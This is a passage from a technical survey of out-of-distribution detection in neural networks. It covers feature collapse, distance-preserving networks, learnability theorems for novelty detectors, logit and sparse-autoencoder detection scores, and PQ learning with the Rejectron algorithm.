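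This result does not cover a variable that was constant in training, because the proof assumes that every variable has positive entropy. A constant has zero mutual information with everything, including a perfect copy of the input, so I(x_d; z) = 0 would not show that the network had dropped it. Even for a domain feature that did vary, the theorem applies to z only on the training distribution and does not determine how the network responds to values outside it.

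*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simpler model in which the input is x = y·a + s, where y is +1 or −1, a is a fixed direction, and s is independent of y. The network computes z = Ax, and training minimises the prediction loss plus a penalty on large weights. Any weight that responds to a direction perpendicular to a adds to the penalty and carries no signal about the label, so an optimal A has no such weights. If deployment adds a new feature δ in such a direction, Aδ = 0 and the representation does not change. This result also covers variables that were constant in training. Without the penalty, the outcome depends on the initial weights. A weight attached to an input that is always zero in training does not affect the training loss, so gradient descent leaves it at its initial random value, and a new feature in that input changes the representation.

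### When the loss is partial

Real networks keep some information about the domain. For this case Yang and colleagues use *Fano's inequality*, which gives a minimum error rate for guessing one variable from another. For the question of whether an input comes from the familiar domain or a new one, it reduces to

H_b(e) ≥ H(d) − I(d; z),

where d is the domain, e the error rate, and H_b(e) the entropy of an event with probability e. These quantities refer to a mixture of familiar and new inputs, since in training alone d never varies. If half the inputs come from a new domain, H(d) is 1 bit. A representation that carries 0.1 bits about the domain then forces an error rate of at least about 32%, whatever the detector. With 0.5 bits the minimum is about 11%.

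The inequality implies that a low error rate proves the representation carries information about the domain, but a high error rate may just mean that the detector uses the information badly. Yang and colleagues therefore say that their experiments do not measure I(x_d; z) or prove that it is zero.

Those experiments use 11 image datasets, each with one kind of subject, such as colon tissue, playing cards or satellite images. Classifiers trained on about two thirds of the classes in each dataset, and the remaining classes served as new inputs from the same domain. Handwritten digits, house numbers, ordinary photographs and chest X-rays served as inputs from other domains. The measure is FPR@95, the share of these new inputs that a detector wrongly accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Random scoring would give 95%. The averages below exclude a dataset of rocks.

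| Representation | Detector | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2 | Nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | Nearest neighbours | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet | Highest class probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet | Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet | Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Frozen DINOv2, then fine-tuned ResNet | Domain filter, then nearest neighbours | 64.3% | 2.5% |

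DINOv2 is a vision model pretrained on a wide variety of images, and ResNet is an older type of image network, here pretrained on ImageNet. "Frozen" means the model received no further training. With the frozen model, the detector rejects almost all images from other domains but misses most new classes within the domain. With the fine-tuned ResNet, it catches more of the new classes but far fewer of the images from other domains. The two DINOv2 rows are the clearest evidence for the theory because they use the same network and the same kind of detector. After fine-tuning on one domain, the share of inputs from other domains that the detector accepts rises from 0.9% to 25.4%.

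The results also show that the loss is far from complete. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from each class's average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary in each direction, cuts the ResNet's figure from 38.9% to 16.2%. If the representation had fully merged the two kinds of input, no function of it could do this.

The last row of the table is Yang and colleagues' *domain filter*, which uses a separate representation for each question. The filter first uses the frozen DINOv2 model to measure the distance from a new image to its 50th nearest training image, and rejects the image if this distance exceeds the value that covers 99% of the training data. Only images that pass go to a second detector, which uses the fine-tuned network. In one test with a colon-tissue classifier, the ReAct detector wrongly accepted 41.0% of chest X-rays on its own and 0.4% with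 the filter in front.

The filter rejects about 1% of familiar inputs by design, and it barely changes the results for new classes in the same domain. It also depends on clean training data. The rock dataset includes what appears to be a marble countertop among its natural rocks, and such outliers pushed the threshold so high that the filtered nearest-neighbour detector still accepted 52.5% of images from other domains. Lowering the coverage from 99% to 98% reduced this to 27.9%. More fundamentally, the same-representation argument also applies to the filter, because if DINOv2 merges a new feature with a familiar one, the filter accepts it too.

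### How well the theorem describes real networks

Taken literally, the theorem implies more compression than occurs in practice. If the label determines the whole representation, then all training images with the same label have identical representations. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real training may not compress this far, for example when a network has many more parameters than it needs or too little regularisation.

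In a 2026 follow-up, Yang and colleagues measured the compression in eight single-domain datasets. They estimated the *effective rank* of each representation, roughly the number of directions in which the familiar data vary appreciably. In six datasets, it was close to the number of classes, which indicates severe collapse. In the rock and household-waste datasets, it was about 62 and 13 times the number of classes, respectively. Even with severe collapse, inputs from other domains usually had more activity outside the main class directions than familiar inputs did, so the representation still reflected the change, though faintly.

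However, detectors did not reliably work better on datasets with less collapse. In the 2025 experiments, Mahalanobis distance on the fine-tuned ResNet accepted 44.2% of inputs from other domains for the rock dataset, which had the least collapse, but only 3.8% for kidney tissue, which had severe collapse. The rock dataset is small and varied, so a detector may have trouble learning what is normal for it even if the representation keeps all the information.

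The independence assumption also rarely holds exactly. In satellite images, the colours that make a picture look like a satellite image also help to separate forest from river. A classifier may therefore keep part of the domain information, and the theorem does not apply to that part. Ice on a road is more dangerous because its features need not overlap with those the model used on dry roads.

The follow-up also tried to prevent the collapse during training by making the network predict both the label and the part of DINOv2's representation that does not separate the classes. For a ResNet, this lowered the average FPR@95 of Mahalanobis distance from 25.6% to 13.9% on other domains, and from 70.1% to 59.1% on new classes in the same domain. The frozen DINOv2 model reached 1.1% on other domains, so a lot of its information did not transfer. Yang and colleagues call the detection of new classes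 within a single domain "largely unsolved".

### Networks that preserve distances

A more general remedy is to constrain the network so that different inputs keep different representations, whichever feature distinguishes them. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied models in which a network computes features and a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that becomes less certain further from its training data, makes the prediction. The uncertainty estimate fails if the network maps unfamiliar inputs close to familiar ones, a problem they call *feature collapse*. The usual training objective encourages this, because part of it improves when the features of training examples lie closer together or along a line. In a two-dimensional demonstration, an unconstrained network mapped the whole plane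 onto a line and placed a point from a region without training data on top of the training data.

The proposed constraint is that φ be *bi-Lipschitz*. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, write it for all pairs of inputs as

K_L·d(x, x′) ≤ d_F(φ(x), φ(x′)) ≤ K_U·d(x, x′),

where d is a distance between inputs, d_F a distance between representations, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound forbids merging two inputs that differ under d. The upper bound stops the network from overreacting to tiny changes.

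One way to enforce this is to use *residual* layers, which add a correction to their input, h(x) = x + g(x). If the correction changes by at most α times the distance between two inputs, with α below 1, the layer preserves at least 1 − α of that distance. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) shows that after n such layers, the distance is between (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ times the original. With α = 0.5 and 20 layers, the lower bound is about one millionth of the original distance, so two inputs may end up almost in the same place. To limit α, engineers use *spectral normalisation*, which scales down a layer's weights whenever they could stretch a distance by more than a chosen factor.

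In practice, networks satisfy the inequality only approximately. Liu and colleagues call strict preservation of distance "both impossible and likely undesirable", since most networks reduce the number of dimensions and a very tight limit makes them less accurate. van Amersfoort and colleagues found that *batch normalisation*, a standard step that rescales activations, could stretch distances up to about 12 times in trained networks, and earlier work had not constrained it. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) adds a penalty to the training loss for departing from the inequality, which encourages networks to satisfy it but does not guarantee that they will. *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee* (2026) shows that reducing dimensions need not violate the inequality if the data lie on a suitable lower-dimensional surface, but an input with a new feature may lie off that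 surface.

Approximate versions have still helped on benchmarks. van Amersfoort and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether the models could distinguish these from images of house numbers. They report AUROC, the probability that a random new input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. One model scored 0.498 without the constraint, no better than chance, and its constrained counterpart scored 0.959. For a second method, the scores were 0.876 without the constraint and 0.958 with it. The constrained and unconstrained models used different network architectures, so the constraint may not account for the whole gain. On the same pair of datasets, Mukhoti and colleagues reached 0.979 with a constrained network and a simple density estimate, compared with 0.944 when an ordinary classifier's uncertainty was the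 novelty score.

### Distance in pixels and difference in meaning

Even a network that satisfied the inequality exactly would preserve only the distance d its designers chose. Suppose d compares pixels, a thin patch of ice changes an image by 1 unit, and two photographs of the same dry road in different light are 100 units apart. With K_L = 0.5 and K_U = 2, the icy image lies at most 2 units from its dry counterpart in the representation, while the two dry images are at least 50 units apart. The icy and dry images remain distinct, but any detector that tolerates ordinary changes of light will accept the icy one. If black ice leaves the pixels unchanged, d is zero and the two representations must be identical.

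Changing one letter can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "the patient is not allergic to penicillin" becomes "the patient is now allergic to penicillin". Liu and colleagues therefore require a distance that reflects meaningful differences, such as one based on how similar two sentences are in meaning rather than on the number of edits between them. Choosing such a distance takes some knowledge in advance of which differences will matter in deployment, which engineers may not have for a new feature.

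The network might learn a better distance, but training for accuracy rewards only distinctions that affected the training labels. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) points out that a constrained network still has some freedom to rearrange its inputs so that distances become more meaningful, and that this improves its accuracy. The difference between ice and dry asphalt never affected the training labels, so learning it would not have improved accuracy in training.

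## Can a detector be guaranteed to notice a new feature?

A representation that keeps ice apart from dry asphalt is of no use until a detector rejects the icy images, and the detector has to learn what to reject from dry roads alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, define what it would take to guarantee this. Familiar inputs come from one distribution and new inputs from another, and deployment mixes the two in unknown proportions. An algorithm A receives n labelled familiar examples S and picks a rule from a class H. The rule should classify familiar inputs correctly and reject new ones. Let R_D(h) be the average loss of rule h on the mixture D. OOD detection is *learnable* over a set of mixtures if some algorithm satisfies, for every D in the set,

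E_S[R_D(A(S))] − inf over h in H of R_D(h) ≤ ε(n),

where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The algorithm only has to approach the best rule in H, so the definition doesn't demand the impossible. But the same A and the same ε(n) must work for every mixture in the set, and many of those mixtures produce identical training data.

### When familiar and new inputs overlap

Suppose black ice doesn't change how a road looks in an image. If 10% of deployed images contain black ice, the best rule accepts every image and errs on 10%. If 90% contain it, the best rule rejects every image and also errs on 10%. The training data and the appearance of the deployed images are the same in both cases, so an algorithm rejects the same fraction r of images in each. Its error rate exceeds the best rule's by 0.8r in the first case and 0.8(1 − r) in the second. In at least one case, the gap is therefore 40 percentage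 points or more, no matter how many images of dry roads the algorithm trained on.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable over all mixtures of familiar and new inputs, for any set of rules H that contains at least two different ways of dividing inputs into accepted and rejected. Even partial overlap between familiar and new inputs makes detection unlearnable if some rules in H make no errors on familiar inputs and others make none on new inputs. No rule can do both, because it would have to accept and reject the same inputs where the two overlap.

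### When they never overlap

Fang and colleagues show that a detector can fail even when the two supports are disjoint, as they are with visible ice. Their theorem covers any H that has a finite VC dimension, can accept arbitrarily many inputs, and contains, for each input, some rule that rejects it. Most neural networks have a finite VC dimension, which normally guarantees learnability in ordinary classification.

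Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relax the definition in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* to find out how much of the failure comes from its strictness. In *uniform* learning, the same number of examples is enough for every pair of familiar and new distributions. In *non-uniform* learning, the algorithm determines when to stop drawing examples, and the number may depend on the pair. They also allow every possible rule and give the algorithm α, the share of inputs that are new.

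Even so, detection is not learnable over all pairs of familiar and new distributions with disjoint supports. Infinitely many pairs fit any finite sample, some with familiar inputs in the gaps between examples and others with new ones. Every algorithm has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) on some pairs, where α is the share of inputs that are new. If 10% of inputs are new, that minimum is 9%, while a rule that accepts everything has an error of 10%, so training improves the worst case by at most one percentage point.

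Further assumptions make detection learnable again. Every row below also assumes disjoint supports.

| Added assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs are more than a known distance τ from all familiar ones | Yes | If the familiar inputs also lie in a region of known maximum diameter |
| The density of familiar inputs, or of new ones, changes at a limited, known rate (Hölder continuity) | Yes | On the same condition |
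| The familiar inputs have a convex support | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| The familiar inputs have a convex support and a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

If a gap of τ separates new inputs from familiar ones, the algorithm accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. It never accepts a new input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training examples fill in the familiar region. If instead the training distribution has a convex support and a density, the algorithm accepts every weighted average of training examples. For a car whose thermometer readings ran from 5 to 30 °C in training, this second rule accepts 17 °C and rejects −10 °C. But if the readings came only from winter and summer, with nothing between 10 and 25 °C, the rule would wrongly accept 17 °C, because the convexity assumption is false.

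These guarantees can require an impractical number of training examples. In the earlier example, a thin patch of ice changed an image by 1 unit and a change of light by 100, so τ has to be below 1. If the familiar images vary in ten independent ways and fill a ball 100 units across, covering it with balls of radius 1 takes at least 50¹⁰ training examples, or about 10¹⁷. A representation that ignored light but not ice could reduce this number. Engineers also can't use training data to verify disjoint supports or a gap of τ, because both conditions depend on the new inputs, so justifying a value of τ requires already knowing something about the new feature.

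Fang and colleagues give a different condition for sets that contain only finitely many distributions of bounded familiar inputs. For each of these distributions, H must contain a single rule that is nearly the best available both on the familiar inputs and on every distribution of new inputs that may accompany them. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient, and conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

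### How detectors score an input

Most practical detectors give each input a score and reject it if the score is too low. A classifier first computes a list of activations z, its representation of the input, and then a *logit* ℓ_k = w_k·z for each class k, leaving out a constant. The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities, p_k = e^{ℓ_k} / Σ_j e^{ℓ_j}. Common scores are:

- softmax confidence, max_k p_k
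- maximum logit, max_k ℓ_k
- energy score, log Σ_j e^{ℓ_j} (the energy itself has the opposite sign)
- Mahalanobis score, −min_k (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k), where μ_k is the average of z for class k and Σ the covariance matrix that the classes share.

Suppose one image has logits of 10 and 2 for two classes, and another has logits of 2 and −6. Softmax confidence is 99.97% for both, because it depends only on the difference between the two logits. The energy score is about 10 for the first and 2 for the second, so a threshold of 5 would reject the second.

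Engineers can set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs, and under exchangeability the detector will accept roughly the same share of familiar inputs in deployment. No such result limits how many new inputs it accepts. That number also depends heavily on the network. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) reports this for two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a ResNet and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The results are averages over eight sets of new images, which range from objects similar to ImageNet's to handwritten digits.

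| Score | Transformer: AUROC | Transformer: FPR@95 | ResNet: AUROC | ResNet: FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.708 | 90.5% | 0.871 | 40.0% |
| Maximum logit | 0.753 | 87.6% | 0.872 | 40.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.894 | 35.2% | 0.740 | 57.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.874 | 37.1% | 0.872 | 34.1% |

The energy score accepts 90.5% of new images with one network and 40.0% with the other. Mahalanobis distance is the best of the four on the transformer and the worst on the ResNet.

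### The familiarity hypothesis

Logits carry some information about new objects, even though the network never trained on them. To explain this, *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that these detectors respond mainly to the absence of familiar features, not to the presence of new ones. A logit is a weighted sum of activations, many of which are high when a learned pattern, such as fur or a wheel, appears in the image. A new object usually contains fewer of the patterns that count towards any known class, so its highest logit is lower.

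In one test, a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes had about ten activations above 1 for images of known classes, but only about six for images of the other four. To find which activations caused this kind of drop, Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including birds, boats and trains, and tested it on seven others, including buses and cats. They blurred the object in familiar images and recorded which activations changed, to identify those that depended on the object and not the background. They compared each new image's logit with the average for familiar images of the predicted class. For the image with the lowest maximum logit, missing positive evidence (activations that normally rise with the object and count in favour of the class) accounted for a drop of 6.2. Activations that count against the class and normally stay low when the object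 is present accounted for another 1.1, and the other two kinds together for less than 0.2. Across all 857 new images, missing positive evidence explained nearly all the variation in the score.

The hypothesis also implies that hiding a familiar object should make it look new. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the familiar objects, the AUROC for telling them from new ones fell from 0.671, which was not high, to 0.540, close to chance. The hypothesis also implies that the maximum logit should beat Mahalanobis distance, which gives every class the same weighting of activations. On CIFAR-10 it did, with an AUROC of 0.883 against 0.597. However, Karmacharya and colleagues found the same order on a ResNet but the opposite order on a transformer, which weakens this support.

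If the hypothesis is right, a network with more specific features should be a better detector. Dietterich and Guyer took ten known classes from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and added 80 others to the training set, but still computed the score from only the ten known classes. The AUROC for detecting ten other classes absent from training rose from 0.757 to 0.886. New images still produced fewer high activations than known ones, so the detector was still measuring familiarity, but with better features. They compare networks with limited features to kittens that Blakemore raised among only vertical or only horizontal stripes. In that study, published in 1970, the cats later failed to respond to lines in the other direction.

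### An object with every familiar feature and a new one

A detector that measures missing familiarity has a predictable blind spot. Suppose a familiar object of class m produces activations z, and an object with all the same features plus a new one produces z + δ. The logit for class m changes by

w_m·δ = Σ_j w_mj δ_j.

If class m gives no weight to the activations in δ, this sum is zero and ℓ_m stays the same. The maximum logit is at least ℓ_m, so it can't fall, and a detector that accepts the familiar object by its maximum logit must also accept the new one. The energy score is at least as high as the maximum logit, so it can't fall below ℓ_m either. Softmax confidence drops only if δ raises the logit of some other class. Mahalanobis distance uses δ, though the change may be small compared with ordinary variation. If δ is zero, the network represents the two objects identically, so every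 score is the same for both.

Dietterich and Guyer describe a photograph that contains a dog and an unknown animal. The dog produces all the usual activations for its class, and the unknown animal goes undetected. They suggest finding each object first and scoring it separately. That could work for an unfamiliar vehicle beside a familiar car, but not for ice, which covers the road and leaves most of the road's features visible. Models also tend to mistake new classes for known ones with high confidence when the two closely resemble each other, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap".

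### Are classifiers the wrong tool?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scores will not solve the problem. Logit-based scores measure whether the model is uncertain about which known label to choose, and distance-based scores measure whether the representation is unusual. Neither measures whether the input comes from a new distribution. When Li and colleagues trained a ResNet only on cats, aeroplanes and trucks and tested it on dogs, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, because the network had not learned to tell cats from dogs.

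Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty causes errors in both directions. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the model is uncertain about the label even though the photograph is familiar. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from new images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In the other direction, logit-based detectors had an average FPR@95 of more than 60% across 14 ImageNet models. Some of those apparent errors may be correct, since one of the test sets, Textures, has about a 20% overlap with ImageNet's classes, but this is too little to explain the whole figure.

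To estimate how much a better score could help, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the representations of both familiar and new images. No real detector has this information. They call the error irreducible where even this "oracle" failed, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear classifier might separate representations that a linear one cannot. They also restricted Mahalanobis distance to the directions in the representation that best revealed the new images, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of new images worsened detection of other sets, so engineers cannot choose them without knowing what the new feature is.

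They then tested several common remedies:

- **Larger models.** Bigger models with more pretraining did better. But on new images similar to ImageNet's, the largest DINOv2 model still had an irreducible error above 5%, and the best available score remained well below the oracle.
- **Outlier exposure.** This method trains the classifier to give equal probabilities to all classes on a collection of outlier images. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it improved detection on most sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the familiar classes, which the model should have gone on classifying.
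- **An extra class for unknown objects.** A network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown", rejected bottles and cans but often missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.
- **Density models.** A model of how probable each input is can fit the familiar data perfectly and still be a poor detector. If familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and new ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with variance 1, the correct density for the familiar inputs gives an AUROC of about 0.855. A wrong density with its mean far to the left gives about 0.921, because it ranks inputs from left to right.

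Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure how much plausible models disagree. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement vanishes as familiar data accumulate, even though new inputs can still occur. They tested this using a Bayesian last layer on a fixed ResNet, with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks as the known classes, and did not retrain ensembles. With more training data, the Bayesian model's detection performance worsened and approached that of a single model.

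Their argument assumes that familiar data eventually determine every parameter, which is false when a variable is constant in those data. In the earlier stopping-distance formula, for example, dry-road data don't constrain c, the effect of ice. If a Bayesian regression starts with a standard deviation of 20 metres for c, independent of the other parameters, it still has that standard deviation after a million dry stops. Its prediction on ice therefore has a standard deviation of at least 20 metres. Disagreement between models can thus reveal a change in a previously constant variable, as long as the representation includes that variable and the prior leaves its effect uncertain.

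### Recovering what the last layer suppresses

The maximum logit can miss new objects partly because the classifier's last step multiplies some activations by weights near zero. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose in *COSTARR* that this is why detectors rely on familiarity. The small weights help the network tell known classes apart, but they also suppress activations that could reveal a new object.

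COSTARR, their detector, uses the activations both before and after this step. Let m be the predicted class, F the activations, and H the products of each activation with its weight for class m. COSTARR joins F and H into one list C and compares it with the average list μ_m for correctly classified training images of that class:

score = λ_m · ½(1 + cos(C, μ_m)),

where λ_m is the maximum logit rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

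Suppose class m has weights of 1 and 0 on two activations, and its typical image has activations (3, 0). An object with the same familiar feature and a new one has activations (3, 4). Both have a logit of 3. The typical image gives C = (3, 0, 3, 0) and the new object gives (3, 4, 3, 0), so the cosine falls from 1 to 0.73 and the score falls by about 14%. For one ImageNet class, the average maximum logit was 8.96 on familiar images and 8.14 on new images that the network assigned to that class. The average COSTARR score was 0.647 on the familiar images and 0.369 on the new ones.

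Rabinowitz and colleagues tested COSTARR on five networks, with a threshold chosen in advance on a separate collection of new images. They measured overall accuracy, counting both correct classifications and correct rejections. On NINCO, a set of new images built to avoid overlap with ImageNet, COSTARR reached 0.693 with a ResNet, compared with 0.675 for softmax confidence and 0.641 for the maximum logit. With Hiera-H, a recent transformer, COSTARR reached 0.788, softmax confidence 0.744 and the maximum logit 0.723. With another recent network, COSTARR beat the previous best method by only 0.001.

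The results support using suppressed activations, but the benefit varies. On a related measure with the ResNet, a version comparing only H scored 0.365 on NINCO, one comparing only F scored 0.681, and the full method scored 0.699. With Hiera-H, the scores were 0.807, 0.809 and 0.812, so the choice of activations hardly mattered. COSTARR also can't recover a feature that never reached F, as can happen after domain feature collapse.

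### Sparse autoencoders as detectors

A network's earlier layers can also contain information that its last layer has lost. Karmacharya and colleagues look for this information using *sparse autoencoders*, which describe a network's activations as a combination of many components, with only a few active for any one input. An encoder computes a strength for each component, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then approximates the original activations from those k strengths. Researchers hope that each component will correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a spider's web.

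Karmacharya and colleagues train one autoencoder for each of several layers, using only familiar images. Their detector, SAID, measures the cosine similarity between an image's component strengths and the average for its predicted class, then averages the result over the layers. On the transformer, it reached an average AUROC of 0.924 and an FPR@95 of 26.4%, better than every score in the earlier table. On the ResNet, it reached 0.896 and 30.5%. Adding the intermediate layers improved the AUROC on every dataset, and early layers were best for textures and damaged photographs. However, results varied widely between datasets. On the transformer, SAID accepted as familiar 3.5% of handwritten digits but 83.8% of SSB-Hard, a set of new classes similar to ImageNet's.

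*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) applies an autoencoder to a transformer's final summary of the image. The method stores the average strengths of each class's most active components and measures how far a new image's proportions depart from them. Its FPR@95 averaged 40.96% over five datasets, compared with 43.40% for the next best method. On the two datasets most similar to ImageNet, it averaged 65.23%. With a different transformer, an existing variant of Mahalanobis distance did better.

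The errors are consistent with the familiarity hypothesis. New plant photographs that the network labelled as plant pots activated many of the components typical of plant pots, though less strongly than photographs of real plant pots did. They activated hardly any of the components typical of rosehips. The autoencoder learned its components from familiar images, so it can represent a new object only with whichever of those components fit best.

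Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* why components that distinguish known classes perfectly may still be poor at excluding new ones. They say a group of components *separates* a concept if all of them are active on every example of the concept and, for every other example in the data, at least one is inactive. *Approximation* is stricter, because it also counts errors in regions without data. In the simplest type of autoencoder, a component is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. If cats lie at −5 along some direction and dogs at 5, a component that is active above 0 separates dogs from cats, but it is also active for a new animal at 40. Keeping only the k strongest components makes the regions where each component is active more irregular but does not confine them to the training data.

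The choice of score can also bring back the blind spot. Oh and colleagues use only the components most typical of the predicted class. If an object activates all of these at their usual strengths, plus one from outside the group, the score barely changes unless the extra component pushes a typical one out of the top k. SAID compares all the components, so its score would fall. Neither detector uses the reconstruction error, where a new feature that no component can describe would show up if the network's activations still carried it.

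## Which guarantees return when a system may refuse to answer or report something new?

The impossibility results for detectors concern algorithms that learn only from familiar inputs and must then detect new ones. In practice, engineers can often collect unlabelled inputs from deployment, such as a day's images from a winter road, before the system has to answer. The system also needs to refuse only the new inputs whose answers the training data don't determine. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) use both facts in *Beyond Perturbations* to define *PQ learning*, named after the distributions of training inputs (P) and deployed inputs (Q).

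The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it will answer, and it refuses everything else. Two quantities measure its performance:

- rej_P, the probability that an input from P falls outside S
- err_Q, the probability that an input from Q falls inside S and h gets it wrong.

An algorithm PQ-learns a class C of rules if, given enough data, it achieves rej_P + err_Q ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ for every P, every Q and every correct rule f in C. P and Q may have no inputs in common, but the correct answers must follow the same rule f in training and deployment.

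The definition limits refusals on training-like inputs because nobody can cap refusals in deployment. If every road is frozen, the system may be right to refuse everything. But the two rates are related by

rej_Q ≤ rej_P + TV(P, Q).

If 20% of deployed images show ice and the rest follow the training distribution, the total-variation distance is 0.2, so a system that refuses 1% of training-like images refuses at most 21% of deployed ones. The error err_Q is a share of all deployed cases, so if the system refuses 90% of them and err_Q is 1%, one in ten of its answers may be wrong.

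### Rejectron

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, *Rejectron*, looks for rules that fit the training data as well as h does but give different answers in deployment:

1. Train h on the labelled examples. At first, accept every input.
2. Search C for the rule c with the highest score, where

   s(c) = (share of the deployed sample that is still accepted and on which c ≠ h) − (n + 1)·(share of training examples on which c ≠ h).

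3. If the highest score is at most ε, stop. Otherwise, refuse every input on which c ≠ h and return to step 2.

Disagreeing with h on even one training example lowers the objective by (n + 1)/n, which is more than the first term can add, so the winning rule always agrees with h on the whole training set.

Few errors remain when the algorithm stops. Suppose h were still wrong on accepted inputs making up more than a fraction ε of the deployed sample. The correct rule f agrees with h on every training example and disagrees with it wherever h is wrong, so f would score above ε and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron doesn't have to identify f for this to hold. Refusals of training-like inputs are also rare. The algorithm never refuses a training example, and it stops after at most 1/ε rounds because each round removes more than a fraction ε of the deployed sample. The refused region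 is therefore built from few rules and contains none of the n training examples, so it is unlikely to contain many future inputs from P.

The resulting theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, err_Q ≤ 2ε* and rej_P ≤ ε*, where

ε* = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n

and d is the VC dimension of C. For d = 1 and δ = 5%, ε* is about 9.4% with 10,000 examples and 1.1% with a million. The bound shrinks roughly as √(d/n), whereas without any shift it would shrink roughly as d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can avoid this slower rate.

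In the two-rule problem, let C contain rule A (y = x1) and rule B (y = x1 XOR x2). Suppose that x2 = 1 in 20% of the deployed sample and that ε is 5%. Both rules fit the training data, so assume training returns A. In the first round, B scores 0.2 because it agrees with A on every training example and disagrees on 20% of the deployed sample. Rejectron then refuses every input on which A and B differ, which is every input with x2 = 1. In the second round, the rules agree on all the remaining inputs, so the best score is 0 and the algorithm stops. As before, no errors remain under either rule. Starting from B gives the same result.

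Rejectron can reject the new cases without instructions to monitor x2, but only if those cases are common enough. If x2 = 1 in only 3% of the deployed sample, B scores below ε and Rejectron answers every case. It may then err on that 3%, which the guarantee allows.

### What the class of rules has to contain

Now suppose that every rule in C depends on x1 alone. If both values of x1 occur in training, y = x1 is the only such rule that fits the data. No alternative has a positive score, so Rejectron stops in the first round and refuses nothing. If rule B holds, it errs on every case with x2 = 1. The theorem no longer applies, because the correct rule is not in C. The same happens if C includes rules that use x2 but the algorithm runs on a representation that omits it. If the system never recorded x2, no choice of C helps.

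A larger class is more likely to contain the correct rule, but it also leads to more refusals. If C contains every possible rule, one of them agrees with h on the training set and disagrees with h on every deployed input outside it, so Rejectron refuses all of those inputs. The class therefore has to contain the correct rule while being restricted enough for the training data to determine the correct answer for some inputs outside the training set.

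Restricting the class of possible rules can let a system answer inputs outside the training support, as parity rules show. A parity rule picks some of the input variables and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Rules A and B are both parity rules. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, observe that a system can PQ-learn parities by refusing every input it cannot obtain by combining training inputs with XOR. Suppose there are three variables and the training inputs are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The input (1, 1, 0) is outside the training support, but for any parity rule its answer is the XOR of the answers to (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the system can answer it correctly. It refuses (0, 0, 1) because the third variable was always 0 in training.

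### Why the deployed batch matters

Some errors can be detected only by examining many inputs together. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans from patients with a new disease. Each scan might pass for normal, but many similar ones together are suspicious. Likewise, a spammer who finds one image that a filter misclassifies can send thousands of near-copies of it. A refusal rule fixed before deployment either catches all the copies or misses them all.

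The researchers tested this with handwritten letters. The training set had 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. In one test, half the deployed images were capitals of the same letters. In the other test, half were copies of misclassified lower-case images, each with one pixel changed imperceptibly. The researchers used a simplified algorithm that trains a classifier to tell training images from deployed ones and refuses the images that look most like deployed ones. With a suitable threshold, it had low error and refusal rates in both tests. SelectiveNet, a refusal method that uses no deployed inputs, had an error rate of 0.81% with the capitals and 76.78% with the copies.

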